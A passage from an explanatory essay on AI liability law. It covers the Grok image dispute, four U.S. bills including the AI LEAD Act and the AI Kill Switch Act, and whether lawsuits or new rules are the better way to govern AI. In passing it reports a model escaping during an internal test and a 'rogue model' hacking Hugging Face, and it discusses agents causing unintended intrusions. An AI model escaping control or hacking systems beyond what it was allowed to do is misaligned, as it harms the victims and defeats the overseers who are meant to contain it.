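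The dispute is an imperfect test for two other reasons. First, the model's developer, xAI, also owned X, the network on which the pictures appeared, and the British and European investigations concerned X's duties as a platform. A developer that only supplied a model to someone else's app would have been further from the harm. Second, xAI was much easier to find and better able to pay than thousands of anonymous users, so the focus on xAI does not prove that it was the most to blame. Users were still responsible for what they published under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

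X responded on January 9 by limiting image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which was a weak form of vetting. On January 14, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use such later improvements to prove that the original design was defective, because companies might then avoid making them. But if the company denies that a safer design was feasible, a plaintiff may use the improvements to show that it was.

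If a user had instead asked Grok to copy a photographer's picture, xAI could have relied on *Cox* and on Grok's many lawful uses to defend itself under copyright law. But neither defense prevents a regulator from asking whether a company assessed its risks.

### Four bills in Congress

The broadest of the four proposals is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It opens with a finding that AI systems "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans to software-based systems". The rest of the bill puts the responsibility mainly on developers.

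Under the bill, a developer would be liable for harm caused by a careless design, careless warnings or a broken express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. A plaintiff claiming careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define that phrase. It is also unclear whether plaintiffs would have to show an alternative design in strict liability claims. If not, they will try to use those claims to avoid the requirement.

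The bill's definitions are broad. "Design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected skills that appear in the system. "Harm" includes financial loss, so the owner of the picture library in Case C would not face the usual obstacle to recovering money lost without physical damage. But only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers can sue under the bill, so a company that owned the library apparently could not bring its own claim. The bill also measures a design defect at the time of "sale or distribution", which fits a model OpenAI sells to customers much better than one that escapes during an internal test.

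The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, which would include the shop owner. She would be liable as a developer only if she substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. If she did neither, a court would have to dismiss her from the lawsuit as long as the developer was a party and could pay. In Cases B and C, this would shift responsibility to the developer, though only for claims under the bill. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the court could make her pay what the developer would have owed. She could then seek reimbursement from the developer, though she might recover little. That risk seems hard to justify for a small shop, which has little ability to judge a developer's finances.

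The limit on waivers is more favorable to her. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive rights, forbid a "forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit their liability for harm the bill covers. A term like xAI's, which requires claims to be brought in Texas and so forbids them elsewhere, would probably be unenforceable for such claims. The effect on a business customer's promise to cover the developer's losses is less certain, because the customer is not giving up a right to sue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, addresses this point more clearly in its *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026). Its proposal would void contracts between businesses that pass a frontier developer's liability on to others.

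According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley defended the AI LEAD Act by comparing AI to a defective toy car. If the toy injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. Reason's opinion article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. National Law Review raises a narrower concern about fairness, because the bill would apply to new lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law. Developers would then answer for designs they chose under different rules. The tracking site PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, so it has not passed either chamber.

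The other three proposals respond more directly to AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties argued at a hearing on September 30, 2026, that makers and users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability for misuse. The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by agents. It would cover the companies that operate agents as well as those that develop them.

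According to Stanciuc, the Hawley-Murphy bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This is the clearest duty to restrict models in any of the four proposals. It would address the gap in Case C, where nobody intended the intrusion, because liability would depend on what the company did beforehand. But the standard needs some detail, because security companies use the same skills to find flaws before criminals do. A reasonable limit might mean vetting the people who get the strongest version, rather than removing the skills for everyone. The criminal part of the bill deserves more caution than the civil part, because a jury's later view of what was reasonable is a poor basis for imprisoning an engineer.

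Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would go further on compensation. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. The Act is at an earlier stage than the others. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

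Such a rule would help the picture library, which would not have to prove what went wrong inside the developer's company. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) likewise argues that victims of catastrophic harm "can't prove what they can't see." But strict liability does not settle which company should pay. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud service and harms another company. If the open model's developer must pay for harm caused by whatever a stranger builds with it, few developers will publish their weights.

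Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the draft was already dated July 13, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The bill would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a dangerous model or slow its use. Developers would also have to report certain incidents and keep records, including the model's weights, for investigators.

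Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports that the bill covers companies with $500 million in revenue or models that use $100 million of computing power. The maximum penalty is $20 million per day according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but $20 million per violation according to the Washington Examiner.

| Proposal | Standard | Who is covered | Status |
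|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care in design and warnings, liability for broken promises, and strict liability for dangerous defects | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system or stand in for an absent developer | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable limits on hacking skills, with civil and criminal liability | Developers and operators of AI agents | Introduced in the Senate, fall 2026 |
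| CLAIM Act | Liability for harm even with reasonable care | Developers of AI agents | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to be able to shut models down, with financial penalties | The largest developers and most expensive models | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

The Kill Switch Act would do little for the shop owner or the photographer, because a company would not shut down a model used by millions over a few copied pictures. The Act is aimed at larger emergencies, where it has an advantage over the liability bills because the power to stop a model is useful while the harm is still happening. However, a developer can switch off the computers it controls, but not the copies of a published model that other people are running. In an August interview, posted as Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu himself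 stressed the danger from "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights are not public.

### Lawsuits or new rules?

The White House has a reasonable case for preferring existing liability law to new rules. Developers know their own systems far better than legislators do, and a company that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. One company might limit an agent's permissions while another pays for better monitoring. A statute requiring a particular filter could be out of date within a year.

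But a company has reason to worry about lawsuits only if victims can win them. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) describes lawmakers and legal experts debating whether to use the hacking statute, the powers of the Federal Trade Commission or new laws, and finds no clear answer under existing law. The hacking statute requires intent, negligence often excludes purely financial loss, and *Cox* protects suppliers even when they know about infringement. Anyone who wants the threat of lawsuits to keep AI safe therefore has a reason to support at least some new legislation. Trahan's draft and the Hawley-Murphy bill are both attempts at such legislation, so liability and new rules are less opposed than the White House suggests.

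Even generous liability rules can fully compensate victims only for harms the developer can afford, such as a deleted database, and not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Lawsuits also take years. For the most dangerous capabilities, requiring developers to test a model before release and keep the power to stop it makes more sense than relying on damages afterward.

New rules carry their own risks. An official with the power to shut down a model might act on a false alarm, and hospitals or shops that relied on the model would lose it without warning. Small developers can't hire staff to handle reporting requirements as easily as large ones can, although the thresholds in the Kill Switch Act reduce that problem. Voluntary standards avoid most of these problems, and two other House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, have proposed some for AI agents. The standards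 would be voluntary for most organizations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the bill would push companies that bid for new federal contracts to meet them. Courts could also use such standards as evidence of what a careful developer does, and the photographer and the picture library could measure the agent against them.
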